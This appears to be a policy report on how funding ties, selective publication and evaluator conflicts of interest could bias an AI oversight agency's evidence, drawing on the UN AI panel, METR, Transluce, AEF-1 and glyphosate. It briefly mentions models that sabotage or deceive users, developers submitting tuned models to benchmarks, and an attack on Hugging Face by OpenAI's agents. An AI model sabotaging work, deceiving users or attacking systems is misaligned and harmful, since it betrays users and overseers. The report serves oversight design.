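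The 0.3 is an assumption, and nobody appears to have measured it for AI evaluations. At 0.1, the 27 studies would be equivalent to between seven and eight unrelated ones. Shared methods may also matter more than shared money, since two teams with rival donors would make the same error if they used the same faulty test. Testing models in different ways could keep errors unrelated even when teams share a donor. The formula also assumes that errors cancel out in the long run, so it doesn't correct the bias from selective publication, which would remain even if all 27 studies were unrelated.

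### Which tests become standard

If evaluators already used the sabotage test, the agency would find it convenient because developers would know how to run it and old scores would be available for comparison. But neither advantage shows that the test detects sabotage.

Some popular safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is in general. Casper and colleagues cite a 2024 review that found this to be true of many benchmarks for harmlessness. A developer could therefore raise its score by making a model more capable but no safer. Companies can also prepare for a particular test once it matters. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, mentions reports that Meta had quietly submitted a specially tuned version of a model to a benchmark and released a different one.

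An international panel's report already includes one evaluator's measure. METR estimates how long a software task can be, measured by the time a skilled person would need, before AI agents usually fail at it. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) repeats in its executive summary that this length has been doubling every four to seven months. Over two years, the tasks would become 11 times as long if the doubling time were seven months, and 64 times as long if it were four. An agency that based its timetable on the wrong end of that range would misjudge the task length after two years by a factor of about six.

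Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object to this sort of borrowing in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. The UN panel warned that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems, but it relied on evidence from developers and groups close to them without explaining how it had allowed for that. The objection is fair, although METR is not a developer and takes no cash from one, and there are few other sources for such figures.

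The flyingpenguin blog post *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* makes a more specific complaint. It says the panel's account of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model cites two Anthropic pages and a post by Mozilla, which took part in Anthropic's programme for using the model. All three sources had an interest in the model, though that did not make them wrong. In June 2026 Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. A panel that used only Anthropic's material could have reported the jump correctly and missed the uncertainty about finding flaws.

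To guard against a poor standard test, the agency could ask people who had no part in designing it to build a second one, and use both. It could also train some models to commit sabotage and see how many the test detects. The expense of either would be small compared with the harm of approving dangerous models for several years.

### Who sits on the expert panel

The people best qualified to judge the sabotage test would include those who designed it or earned their living by running it, and they might sincerely consider it sound. Suppose four such people sat on a panel of 12 and all voted for the test. If the other eight had no stake in it and split evenly, the panel would still endorse it by 8 votes to 4, a two-thirds majority.

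The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the closest existing body to a verification agency. It tells governments which findings have broad scientific support, and a verification agency would also need someone to do this. The panel does not make or enforce rules, and its mandate excludes military uses of AI.

Under the General Assembly's resolution, the Secretary-General issues an open call and recommends 40 people, taking account of expertise, region and gender. The Assembly then appoints them for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the candidates (Guterres, in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*).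 The Assembly appointed the 40 in February 2026.

The American representative called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, Euronews (2026) reported. Ukraine supported the panel but raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Both complaints were about the power of states, and a panel with no company ties would still have faced them.

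The resolution requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts, and members to keep their disclosures up to date, but it does not require anyone to publish these disclosures. Voluntary contributions to the panel must be published, and have come from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and from the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund backed by technology money. Tucker and colleagues pointed out in July that the panel had named these donors but had given no amounts or conditions. They added that this was not evidence of capture.

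Tucker and colleagues disclosed ties of their own. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the website that published their article has received money from the Omidyar Network. They also wondered whether governments could alter the panel's findings, as they can with the summaries of the UN's climate panel. The UN's rules are reassuring here because the panel's findings need no UN review or approval.

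### The Byline Times report

On 25 September 2026 the British newspaper Byline Times published a more serious charge in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026). The article reported that the supposedly independent panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies the panel had assessed. Public records confirm several ties of this general kind. The employment details below come from the United Nations' *Panel Members*.

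| Tie | What public records show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Members' employers | Joëlle Barral works at Google DeepMind, whose parent company owns part of Anthropic. Silvio Savarese works at Salesforce, another investor in Anthropic. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse works at Microsoft, a large shareholder in OpenAI | Whether they take part in discussions of those companies |
| A co-chair's non-profit | Yoshua Bengio is co-president of LawZero, whose first donors included Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy | What he declared to the UN, and what it decided |
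| The panel's own donors | Three governments and the Omidyar Network Fund | The amounts and any conditions |

The most direct tie is through the panel members' employers, which the UN never hid. Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta, is also a member. But four of the 40 members cannot settle much by themselves, and a panel without anyone from industry would know less about how companies build and test their models.

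The LawZero tie is indirect. Tallinn and Eric Schmidt were early investors in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy once funded OpenAI. This gives Bengio no financial stake in either company, and he has long called for stronger controls on both. If the money influences him, it is more likely to affect which risks seem important to him than to make him lenient. The panel's report gives frontier AI and catastrophic risk much more attention than the harms of existing systems. Tucker and colleagues observed that this emphasis matched the research interests of prominent members, though they did not doubt those members' integrity. The emphasis may be correct, but the panel did not explain how it ranked its topics.

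According to Ahmed, the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest. This concedes less than it may seem to, because the disclosure rule already assumes that some members will have them. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, says that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on remedies where necessary, including withdrawal from particular decisions (recusal). He considers this good practice. It is better than having no procedure, but outsiders cannot tell who withdrew from which decisions, so they have to trust the UN that the remedies worked.

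Part of the trouble is that governments could not agree on detailed rules when they created the panel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that they adopted a vague resolution instead. For the UN-backed panels on climate and biodiversity, a meeting of all member states sets the conflict-of-interest policy.

Stricter rules would not necessarily cover every tie. European Commission (2025) says experts on the scientific panel for the EU's AI law should be independent of any provider of AI systems, which would exclude an employee of Google DeepMind. A grant from an investor in Anthropic would not obviously disqualify an expert, since the investor is not a provider. Bengio also sits on the EU panel.

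Kahl is mainly concerned that each institution checks an expert's role there and nobody considers the roles together. Bengio also chaired the International AI Safety Report, a separate review for governments. According to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures*, the chair had the final say over who wrote the text. LawZero received a grant of up to £697,756 from the British alignment programme Bengio advises. A minister told the House of Lords that the advisers had no part in choosing grants, which answers the most obvious worry, but the reply did not cover what interests they had declared.

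An agency would need to account for this overlap when several panels agreed. If three panels shared enough members, writers and sources for their errors to have a correlation of 0.5, then by the formula above they would provide only as much evidence as one and a half independent panels. The simplest correction would be to appoint more people who had not served on the other panels, though some of them would know less about frontier AI.

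### How hard the rule is to reopen

Once the agency had adopted the sabotage test, developers would design their models to pass it and governments would base their inspections on it. Anyone who later found a flaw in the test would have to persuade people who had already spent money relying on it.

Voting rules could make corrections harder. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty gives the United States and China vetoes, so a correction that hurt either country might never pass. Larger groups that require unanimous consent have a similar problem, even when most members are willing. If ten governments must all consent and each has an independent 90% chance of doing so, a proposal has only a 35% chance of passing.

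A correct finding can later become false. A computing limit that was safe when the agency set it would allow more capable models as training methods improved. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, reviewing the limit every six months would keep it from loosening by as much as twofold between reviews.

Regular reviews are the usual remedy. The UN panel must report every year. The EU's panel must review its rules of procedure at least every two years under the European Commission's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), but that requirement doesn't cover its scientific conclusions. An agency could go further and give each finding an expiry date. It would have to specify what happens on that date. If a finding that small models are harmless lapsed, thousands of ordinary developers might suddenly need permits.

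Rules can also be too easy to change. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce made Anthropic disable two models worldwide, then reversed the order after 18 days. Tucker and colleagues cite this as an example of reckless use of discretion. Companies and governments would lobby constantly if they thought an agency might reverse a decision in under three weeks. Fixed review dates, with an exception for emergencies, would give them fewer opportunities to lobby.

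### Glyphosate: two agencies and a ghostwriting dispute

Most of these problems appeared in the long argument over glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority, EFSA, concluded glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard.

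The two agencies had reviewed different evidence. IARC considered only publicly available studies, including research on commercial weedkillers, which contain other chemicals too. EFSA focused on glyphosate itself and also used confidential studies that manufacturers had submitted to get it approved. Each approach had a weakness, because IARC left out the confidential studies and EFSA relied partly on evidence that outsiders could not check. In 2019 an EU court annulled EFSA's refusal to release some of the confidential studies.

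IARC's approach could leave out good evidence. The Agricultural Health Study, a large US government project on pesticide users, had unpublished data that showed no clear link between glyphosate and cancer. Reuters reported in 2017 that the chair of IARC's panel had known about the data, but a rule meant to keep out unverifiable company research excluded them. Later that year, the researchers published an analysis of more than 54,000 people and found no statistically significant link.

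The industry's influence was clearest in a 2000 review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, which concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. It became one of the most cited papers on glyphosate. Emails made public in American lawsuits in 2017 suggested that employees of Monsanto, which made Roundup, had helped write the review without being named as authors. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, says Monsanto's role did not amount to authorship and was acknowledged in the paper.

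The journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* retracted the review in late 2025. The journal's editor cited doubts about who had written it and whether Monsanto had paid the authors, and objected that the review's conclusions on cancer relied only on Monsanto's unpublished studies. The retraction came 25 years after publication and eight years after the emails. By then the EU had renewed glyphosate's approval twice.

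The retraction does not show that glyphosate causes cancer or that EFSA was wrong. A regulator that had examined the original experiments did not need the review. The risk of being misled was greater for anyone who had relied on the review as an independent summary, or counted later papers repeating its conclusion as further evidence.

An AI agency would have to make the same choice about what to read. It would miss most tests of unreleased models if it used only public studies, but outsiders would be unable to check some of its reasons if it accepted confidential ones. It could reduce the problem by reaching one conclusion from the public evidence and another from all the evidence, so that readers would at least know when the confidential studies had changed the result.

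### Errors that make the agency too lax or too strict

The same path could lead to mistakes in either direction. Suppose the agency tests 100 models a year, and ten of them are dangerous. Its expert panel believes that the sabotage test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. The agency therefore expects to approve one dangerous model and block nine safe ones.

If the published studies overstated the share of dangerous models the test catches, and the true share is only 60%, the agency will approve four dangerous models. Critics of company funding fear this error most. But the studies might instead have understated how often the test fails safe models. If it really fails 40% of them, the agency will block 36 safe models, some of which might have helped doctors or found security flaws before criminals did.

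Selective publication could cause the second kind of error as easily as the first. Donors and journalists may take more interest in a study that shows an AI system misbehaving than in one that finds no misbehavior. If alarming results were twice as likely to be published, a panel would see 18 alarming studies and 9 reassuring ones, even though researchers had produced equal numbers of each.

Companies might also gain from strict rules. Hiscott describes a cynical interpretation in which AI leaders exaggerate the dangers so that governments will turn to them for guidance. That would give the industry more control over its own oversight. A large company might welcome a test that failed too many safe models, if it had the staff to appeal and its competitors did not.

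### Should policy wait for better evidence?

If the evidence may be biased, the agency also has to decide what to do while it is uncertain. Casper and colleagues argue that strict demands for evidence can favour industry. Companies hold much of the relevant information, fund much of the research, and benefit if governments wait for complete evidence before acting. For decades, tobacco and fossil fuel companies paid for research that cast doubt on the risks of their products, then cited that doubt as a reason to wait.

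They add that past experience is a poor guide to rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart in 1986. Those nine successes were weak evidence of safety because, at the usual 95% confidence level, they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28% per launch.

Their own example of a hidden interest is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), which called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt costly, far-reaching rules. Five of its 17 authors had ties to technology companies that the article did not disclose. Coefficient Giving had helped fund a hacking benchmark by one of the five, Percy Liang, so the same researcher can have ties to both sides of this debate. A note added to the article after publication said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name them.

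People who want to wait for evidence have good arguments too. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a disaster from AI more capable than today's, because there are no past cases to learn from. Martin Casado, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to first establish what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computers. His firm invests in AI companies, but the question is still a good one. Restricting a model because it can explain how to make a poison achieves little if any library has the same explanation.

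Casper and colleagues ask readers to guess whether certain quotations came from opponents of AI regulation or from defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels, and the two groups' quotations are hard to tell apart. The similarity shows that a call for more evidence can be a delaying tactic, but not that any particular call is one, because people would use the same words if the evidence really were poor.

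The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Casper and colleagues mainly want rules that would produce evidence, and they list 15 goals for such rules. Hiscott's examples include registering models, documenting risky behaviour and monitoring a model's effects. The 2024 article also called for a registry, evaluations and incident reports, though it did not specify what regulators should do about them. Such rules would be useful whether or not AI turned out to be dangerous, so a demand for proof of danger is a weak reason to delay them.

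The main disagreement is over bans and other burdensome limits. Some of the missing evidence has emerged since 2024, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but nobody can wait for direct evidence of a catastrophe before acting to prevent it. The UN panel calls this an "evidence dilemma", because proof may come too late to be useful. But a mistaken ban could last for years if it were as hard to reopen as the rules described above.

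If *p* is the probability that a model is dangerous, restricting it makes sense when *p* times the harm from wrongly allowing it exceeds (1 − *p*) times the harm from wrongly restricting it. An agency that refused to act until it was 95% sure a model was dangerous would be treating restricting a safe model as 19 times as bad as allowing a dangerous one. If it instead thought allowing a dangerous model was nine times as bad as restricting a safe one, it should act once *p* passed 10%.

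The agency could require different standards of evidence for different actions. A thirty-day pause in a single training run is a relatively small burden, and the agency could end it early if the suspicion behind it proved false, so a few imperfect studies could be enough to order one. A permanent ban on a research method would need much stronger evidence, including some from people with different methods and different funders.

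## How much protection do evaluators' current independence rules give?

An agency that wanted evidence from people with different funders would first need to know who the funders were and what they owned. At present, it would have to rely mostly on rules that evaluators have written for themselves to get this information. These rules deal fairly well with money directly from an AI company, but do much less about a donor who owns shares in the tested company without working there, or about an evaluator's hope of being invited back.

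### How METR, Transluce and others handle money

METR and Transluce both assess leading developers but have almost opposite rules on donations. The table draws on METR's account of its funding and on Transluce's independence policy, last updated in November 2026.

| | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Money from AI companies | Refuses it | May accept it, including fees for evaluations, and publishes the share of revenue each year |
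| Gifts from the companies' employees | Refuses them | Accepts them, and publishes the share of revenue each year |
| Free model use and credits | Accepts them for evaluations, research and engineering | May accept them, and discloses them in the research that uses them |
| Staff with a conflict of interest | Reduces the conflict where possible | Keeps anyone with a job at the developer, or a significant financial interest in it, off the evaluation |
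| Disclosure with results | Any conflict that remains | Relevant conflicts, including funding from the developer, its immediate competitors or their employees |

METR's *Why donate?* rules out gifts "made by or at the direction of" frontier companies' employees. The words "at the direction of" matter more now that Anthropic is listed, because many employees may give through donor-advised funds. The fund would then be the legal donor, but an employee who told it to send money to METR would still be directing the gift. METR would have to refuse the gift, and presumably also any shares that Anthropic had added to the employee's pledge.

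METR's rule may be hard to enforce for small gifts. METR recommends a donation website that passes money on in batches, so it may have to rely on donors to identify themselves. But the rule also rules out one of the largest new sources of money in the field, and METR's willingness to give that up is a fairly good sign that it takes the rule seriously.

METR's exception for free tokens is weaker. METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as for testing the donor's models, and credits for general use are close to cash. METR has also received donations from Schmidt Sciences and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn, who respectively back these two funders, both invested in Anthropic in 2021. METR names the funders, but a reader would need to know Anthropic's funding history to see the connection.

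Transluce relies on disclosing funding ties, while METR relies on refusing them. Transluce has disclosed that more than a third of its 2025 revenue came from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. It also turns down money that would give a funder editorial control or put a subject off limits. If it ever carries out a paid evaluation, it will require the developer to disclose the payment when using the results as evidence. This rule is useful because people are more likely to read the developer's announcement than the evaluator's report.

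Transluce's recusal rule covers board members and supervised contractors as well as employees, but it does not define a "significant" financial interest. A tester with $20,000 of Anthropic shares might therefore not know whether the rule applies to her. The policy does define "direct equity", which excludes shares in diversified funds, but does not use the term elsewhere.

Apollo Research charges the companies it evaluates, so it needs different rules. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks for a fair market price and refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome. Outside those contracts, it refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. A month after Apollo published these norms, the AI companies' joint fund named it as a grant recipient. Four of the companies that Apollo might test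 had paid into the fund. The grant did not necessarily break the rule, because it came from the fund and not from a single client, but the rule refers to "organizations" and leaves unclear whether it covers companies' money given through a joint fund.

Epoch AI now discloses which companies commission its work, but neither Epoch nor Apollo publishes how much each company pays. AVERI and Transluce both accept gifts from companies' employees. An agency comparing these groups could see that ties exist but could not rank them by size.

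### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1, published by the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, is the field's attempt at a common standard. Transluce's *Governance* says that Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. The standard is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist. METR used it for its Frontier Risk Report on four companies' internal AI agents.

Its main provisions on independence are in section 2:

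- Under 2.2, the "system provider" (the developer of the model being tested) must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- Under 2.3, the evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy for its independent evaluations and put it into practice.
- Under 2.4, it must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. Numbered items make this more specific. Item 3 covers shareholdings, including a stake that a competitor owns in the evaluator. Item 5 asks whether any of the evaluation's staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".

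Of these rules, only 2.2 prohibits a relationship altogether. An evaluator with a serious conflict of interest could still meet the other two if it had a policy and disclosed the conflict.

After Bak-Coleman's first post on the Forum's members, some people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1 as their answer. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the standard cites almost nothing from the large literature on conflicts of interest, although medical journals have dealt with the subject for decades. He gives a hypothetical example. A brother and sister found an AI company, and their father invests in it. The brother gives his sister his shares, leaves, and starts an evaluator with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. According to Bak-Coleman, none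 of the specific questions in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

He is probably right about the questions, but his example understates what the standard requires. A job offer from the company under evaluation is a potential conflict on any ordinary reading, so the general duty in 2.4 would require the brother to disclose it. But people filling in a checklist tend to answer only the listed questions, and an evaluator with a job offer can truthfully answer "no" to a question about simultaneous employment without mentioning the offer.

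### Past and future jobs

METR's assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research came out two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No", which was correct. Bak-Coleman knew about the talks because METR had disclosed them elsewhere in the same report.

METR therefore told readers more than the question required, which counts in its favour, but the disclosure did not remove the conflict. The conflict was probably serious by METR's own test of what a reasonable outsider would trust, at least for the parts the evaluator worked on. METR could have asked the evaluator to suspend the talks until publication or move to another project. The test is broad enough to cover almost any conflict, but METR applies it to itself and has an obvious interest in the result.

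Bak-Coleman's other two cases concern evaluators' past work for OpenAI. Luke Hewitt advised the company on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to the safety document for GPT-4o, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the model. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not list his earlier job. Neither case is evidence of a biased finding, and a former employee may be harsher on a company than an outsider.

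AEF-1 could easily close this gap by adopting the period used by the journal *PNAS*, which treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before an author submitted a paper. AEF-1 could require evaluators to disclose any work for a developer during that period without disqualifying anyone. Barring everyone who had done such work would exclude many of the few people qualified to test frontier models.

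### Competitors, families and friends

Section 2.2 is about control by the company under evaluation, so it would not stop OpenAI from controlling an evaluator that assessed Anthropic. That evaluator would have a reason to be too harsh, because a harsh report on Anthropic could greatly benefit OpenAI. Guidelines from two American heart associations are stricter and treat a tie to a company as relevant if its drug or device competes with one under discussion. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations it affects.

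Goodfire, one of the evaluators working inside OpenAI, received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not disqualify Goodfire for that alone. The public announcements do not indicate whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, so Goodfire has had reasons to please both rivals. These reasons might partly offset each other, but that is not a reliable safeguard.

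Bak-Coleman also thinks AEF-1 is too lenient about relatives, friends and colleagues. Transluce's automatic recusal is similarly limited, because it applies to a financial interest that a tester has through a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant. If a tester's sister owned $50 million of the tested company's shares, any recusal would be up to Transluce's judgement.

Friendships are harder to write rules for. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI companies' employees and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) praises METR's candour but argues that METR could not meet the standard for financial auditors. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people whose books she was checking would generally be considered to have a conflict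 of interest.

The comparison is fair, although accountancy has far more people with no personal ties to the company they are auditing. METR's statement is too general to be much use, because a reader cannot tell whether the person with a close friend at Anthropic wrote the section on Anthropic. Without naming anyone's friends, each report could give the number of people on the team who had a partner, close relative or housemate at the company and explain what part they played.

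### The hope of future access

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 cannot deal with the pressure created by evaluators' hopes of future access. This is correct, and rewriting the checklist would not help much, because almost every evaluator of frontier models hopes to test the next one. If the form asked about this, nearly all of them would tick "yes", and an agency could not tell from the answers which of them had softened a report.

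An evaluator can still disclose that the pressure affected particular decisions, as METR did after investigating OpenAI's agents. But this only happens if the investigators notice the effect and are willing to admit it.

Changing the agreement between the company and the evaluator would give more protection. Suppose a company committed to four assessments by the same evaluator over two years and could not cancel because of the findings. The evaluator could write the first three reports without worrying that critical findings would lose it the next assessment. That worry would return with the fourth report unless the company agreed to the next series before that assessment began.

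### When the main donor owns shares in the company

Bak-Coleman's remaining complaint is that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. For example, a hypothetical evaluator called Northgate could get $3 million of its $5 million annual budget from one donor who owns $400 million of shares in the company whose model Northgate is testing.

If a bad report lowered the share price by 1%, she would lose $4 million on paper, which is more than she gives Northgate in a year. She may not care or ever mention it, but Northgate's director can work out the same figure.

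How the existing rules would treat her $3 million depends largely on where she works.

| Who the donor is | METR's rule on gifts | Transluce's published revenue figures |
|---|---|---|
| A current employee of the company | Refuse the gift | Include it in the employees' share |
| A former employee who left last month and kept her shares | No stated ban | Leave it out |
| An outside investor who never worked there | No stated ban | Leave it out |

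She has the same shares and interest in the report in all three cases. Both policies apply to her only while she is an employee, because Transluce counts people who worked at a developer when they donated and METR's ban also refers to employees. Transluce promises to publish, alongside its results, information relevant to potential conflicts. That could include an investor's stake, but the policy does not specifically require Transluce to disclose one.

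The gap for former employees will probably grow as Anthropic's staff become able to sell their shares and some of them leave. Suppose 40% of an evaluator's revenue comes from current employees. If the donors of half that money leave the company and give the same amounts the next year, the published figure will fall to 20%. The evaluator will look more independent, even though its income will still depend on the same people and the same share price.

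AEF-1 would not stop the gift either. The donor is not the system provider, so 2.2 does not apply to her. The general duty in 2.4 would arguably require Northgate to disclose her shares if it knew about them, but investors do not have to tell charities what they own. Even a well-informed reader cannot trace some stakes, such as the Anthropic shares that Moskovitz and Tuna moved to a non-profit they have not named.

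A better rule would require major donors, such as those who provide more than 10% of an evaluator's income, to declare any large shareholding in an AI developer. The evaluator would publish these declarations next to the donors' names. Some donors would object to the loss of privacy. If an evaluator could not afford to lose such a donor, that would suggest its independence is limited.

### Anthropic's rule for its own reviewers

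The February 2026 revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy recommended outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. By then, Anthropic had started to give a METR team access like that of its employees. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

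Northgate would probably pass this test even if the company were Anthropic. It owns no Anthropic shares and takes no money from Anthropic, but 60% of its budget comes from someone who would lose millions if Anthropic's share price fell. The rule also wouldn't cover gifts from Anthropic's employees, which Karnofsky, who led the February revision, thought such reviewers might receive.

The form of a gift can also matter more than it should under these rules. If an employee gives Northgate $1 million of Anthropic shares and Northgate keeps them, it has a stake in Anthropic, but it has none if she sells the shares and donates the cash. Holding the shares is worse, because Northgate loses money as soon as the price drops, but next year's donation depends on the price in both cases.

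"Operationally" is harder to apply. Any evaluator working inside Anthropic needs its computers, records and permission, and METR also uses free tokens from AI companies. Nobody could do the job if the condition ruled all of this out. A more workable test would be whether the evaluator could survive if the company ended its access. METR probably could, because it has donors and other companies' models to study. Accenture certainly could, but if it also had a large business helping clients adopt Anthropic's products, it would have that business to lose.

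Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges replied that METR has too few staff for such a role and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges is right about authority. METR can publish criticism, but it cannot order Anthropic to do anything, and Anthropic's statement of principles does not give METR a legal right to stay.

### The letter on embedded evaluators

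On 18 September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter on evaluators who work inside AI companies. On some points, the letter is more demanding than AEF-1. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Arvind Narayanan and the heads of several organisations that might do this kind of evaluation.

Under the letter's terms, AI companies should not own or govern these evaluators or have other significant commercial business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings. The rule on other business could affect Apollo, which is assessing OpenAI from the inside and plans to sell software for monitoring AI agents. If OpenAI became a large customer, Apollo would no longer meet this condition. Apollo's own norms mention only grants and investments. Northgate's donor would again be acceptable under these minimums, since she is neither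 a company nor a customer.

The signatories also want each company to bring in several evaluators with different expertise and let them explain where they disagree. They want evaluators to have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, and to be able to speak directly to the board. They say companies should not punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and to make this credible they ask for limits on retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after a bad report. The letter does not explain how an evaluator could keep its access, which only the company can provide.

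The letter would let a company remove material from a publication only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and only through a time-limited process. Two of METR's recent projects at Anthropic show that current practice is far from this standard.

| | October 2026 review | November 2026 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One section of an Anthropic risk report | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research |
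| Evidence | The internal version of that report | Much wider access to non-public information |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto publication or remove any part | To remove any non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR had agreed to the October review before Anthropic announced its new approach, and METR expected later terms to be different. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed the veto and reported that METR had made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments, none to its conclusions.

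Anthropic removed far more under the November terms, even though they were better, probably because METR had seen more that was worth keeping secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic made the redactions to keep out confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and tell readers whether its findings depended heavily on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

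This disclosure is careful, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgment of evidence they cannot see. Much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain what to make of it. An outside expert might have read it differently. When an evaluator has better access, the public may have to trust its judgment more, so its conflicts of interest matter more. During this assessment, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic.

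The letter might not have changed the result, because Anthropic could describe most information that would help its rivals as intellectual property. The time limit applies to the redaction process, so it would prevent long delays but would not require the company to release the redacted information later. A company could agree to release the evidence it had redacted after, say, 18 months, when it would be less useful to competitors. That would be too late for a decision about the current model, but it would let others check whether METR had judged the evidence well.

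### What disclosure can and cannot do

Critics can use evaluators' disclosures against them. Gyges quoted METR's statement about its staff's friendships, and Bak-Coleman found the job talks in METR's report. Transluce's dependence on employees' gifts is public because Transluce publishes it. An evaluator with the same ties that disclosed none of them would have looked more independent. If agencies and journalists punish the groups that disclose most, other groups will learn to disclose less.

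Agencies should therefore count missing information against an evaluator. An agency can weigh a tie that an evaluator reports as 30% of its income, but if the evaluator publishes nothing, the share could be 5% or 95%. Assuming the lower figure would reward evaluators for not disclosing their ties.

Rules that rely on people to report their own ties also miss many of them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked social media papers and found that readers would have missed the industry ties in about three in five of the papers that had them, even though the journals had long-standing policies and professional editors. AEF-1, by contrast, is a year old, and evaluators fill in its checklist themselves.

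Readers cannot tell from even a complete disclosure whether a funding tie biased a result, or by how much. Suppose an agency bans models that deceive their users in more than 5% of tests. Northgate reports a rate of 4% and discloses its donor's shares. The model should pass if the tie had no effect, but if the tie led Northgate to choose tests that found only half the deception, the true rate is 8% and the model should fail. The disclosure gives the agency a reason to worry, but the agency still has to pay someone else to test the model again.

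Disclosure also leaves the incentive in place. A tester who wants a job at Anthropic still wants it after METR discloses this, and readers can't tell how much her hopes affected the findings. For this kind of conflict, taking her off the project is better than disclosing it. Disclosure is more suitable for old or minor ties, where the loss of expertise from excluding people would outweigh the benefit.

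An agency could at least check that the declarations were complete. Suppose an evaluator submitted 100 declarations from staff and donors, and 20 of them left out something important. An outsider who chose ten at random and checked them against employment records, company filings and the donors' own statements would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one faulty declaration. The check would take perhaps a few days, and evaluators would know to expect it.

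## Which stronger safeguards have been proposed or tried in other fields?

Some other fields have gone beyond disclosure and changed who chooses the inspector, who pays, or who judges the evidence. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat provides the best evidence that such changes can make inspectors more truthful.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, many of Gujarat's more polluting factories have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. Factories chose and paid their auditors, although auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their licence for a false report. The average audit cost about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while proper measurements at a typical textile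 plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably never took the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly placed about half of them, 233 plants, under new rules:

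- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
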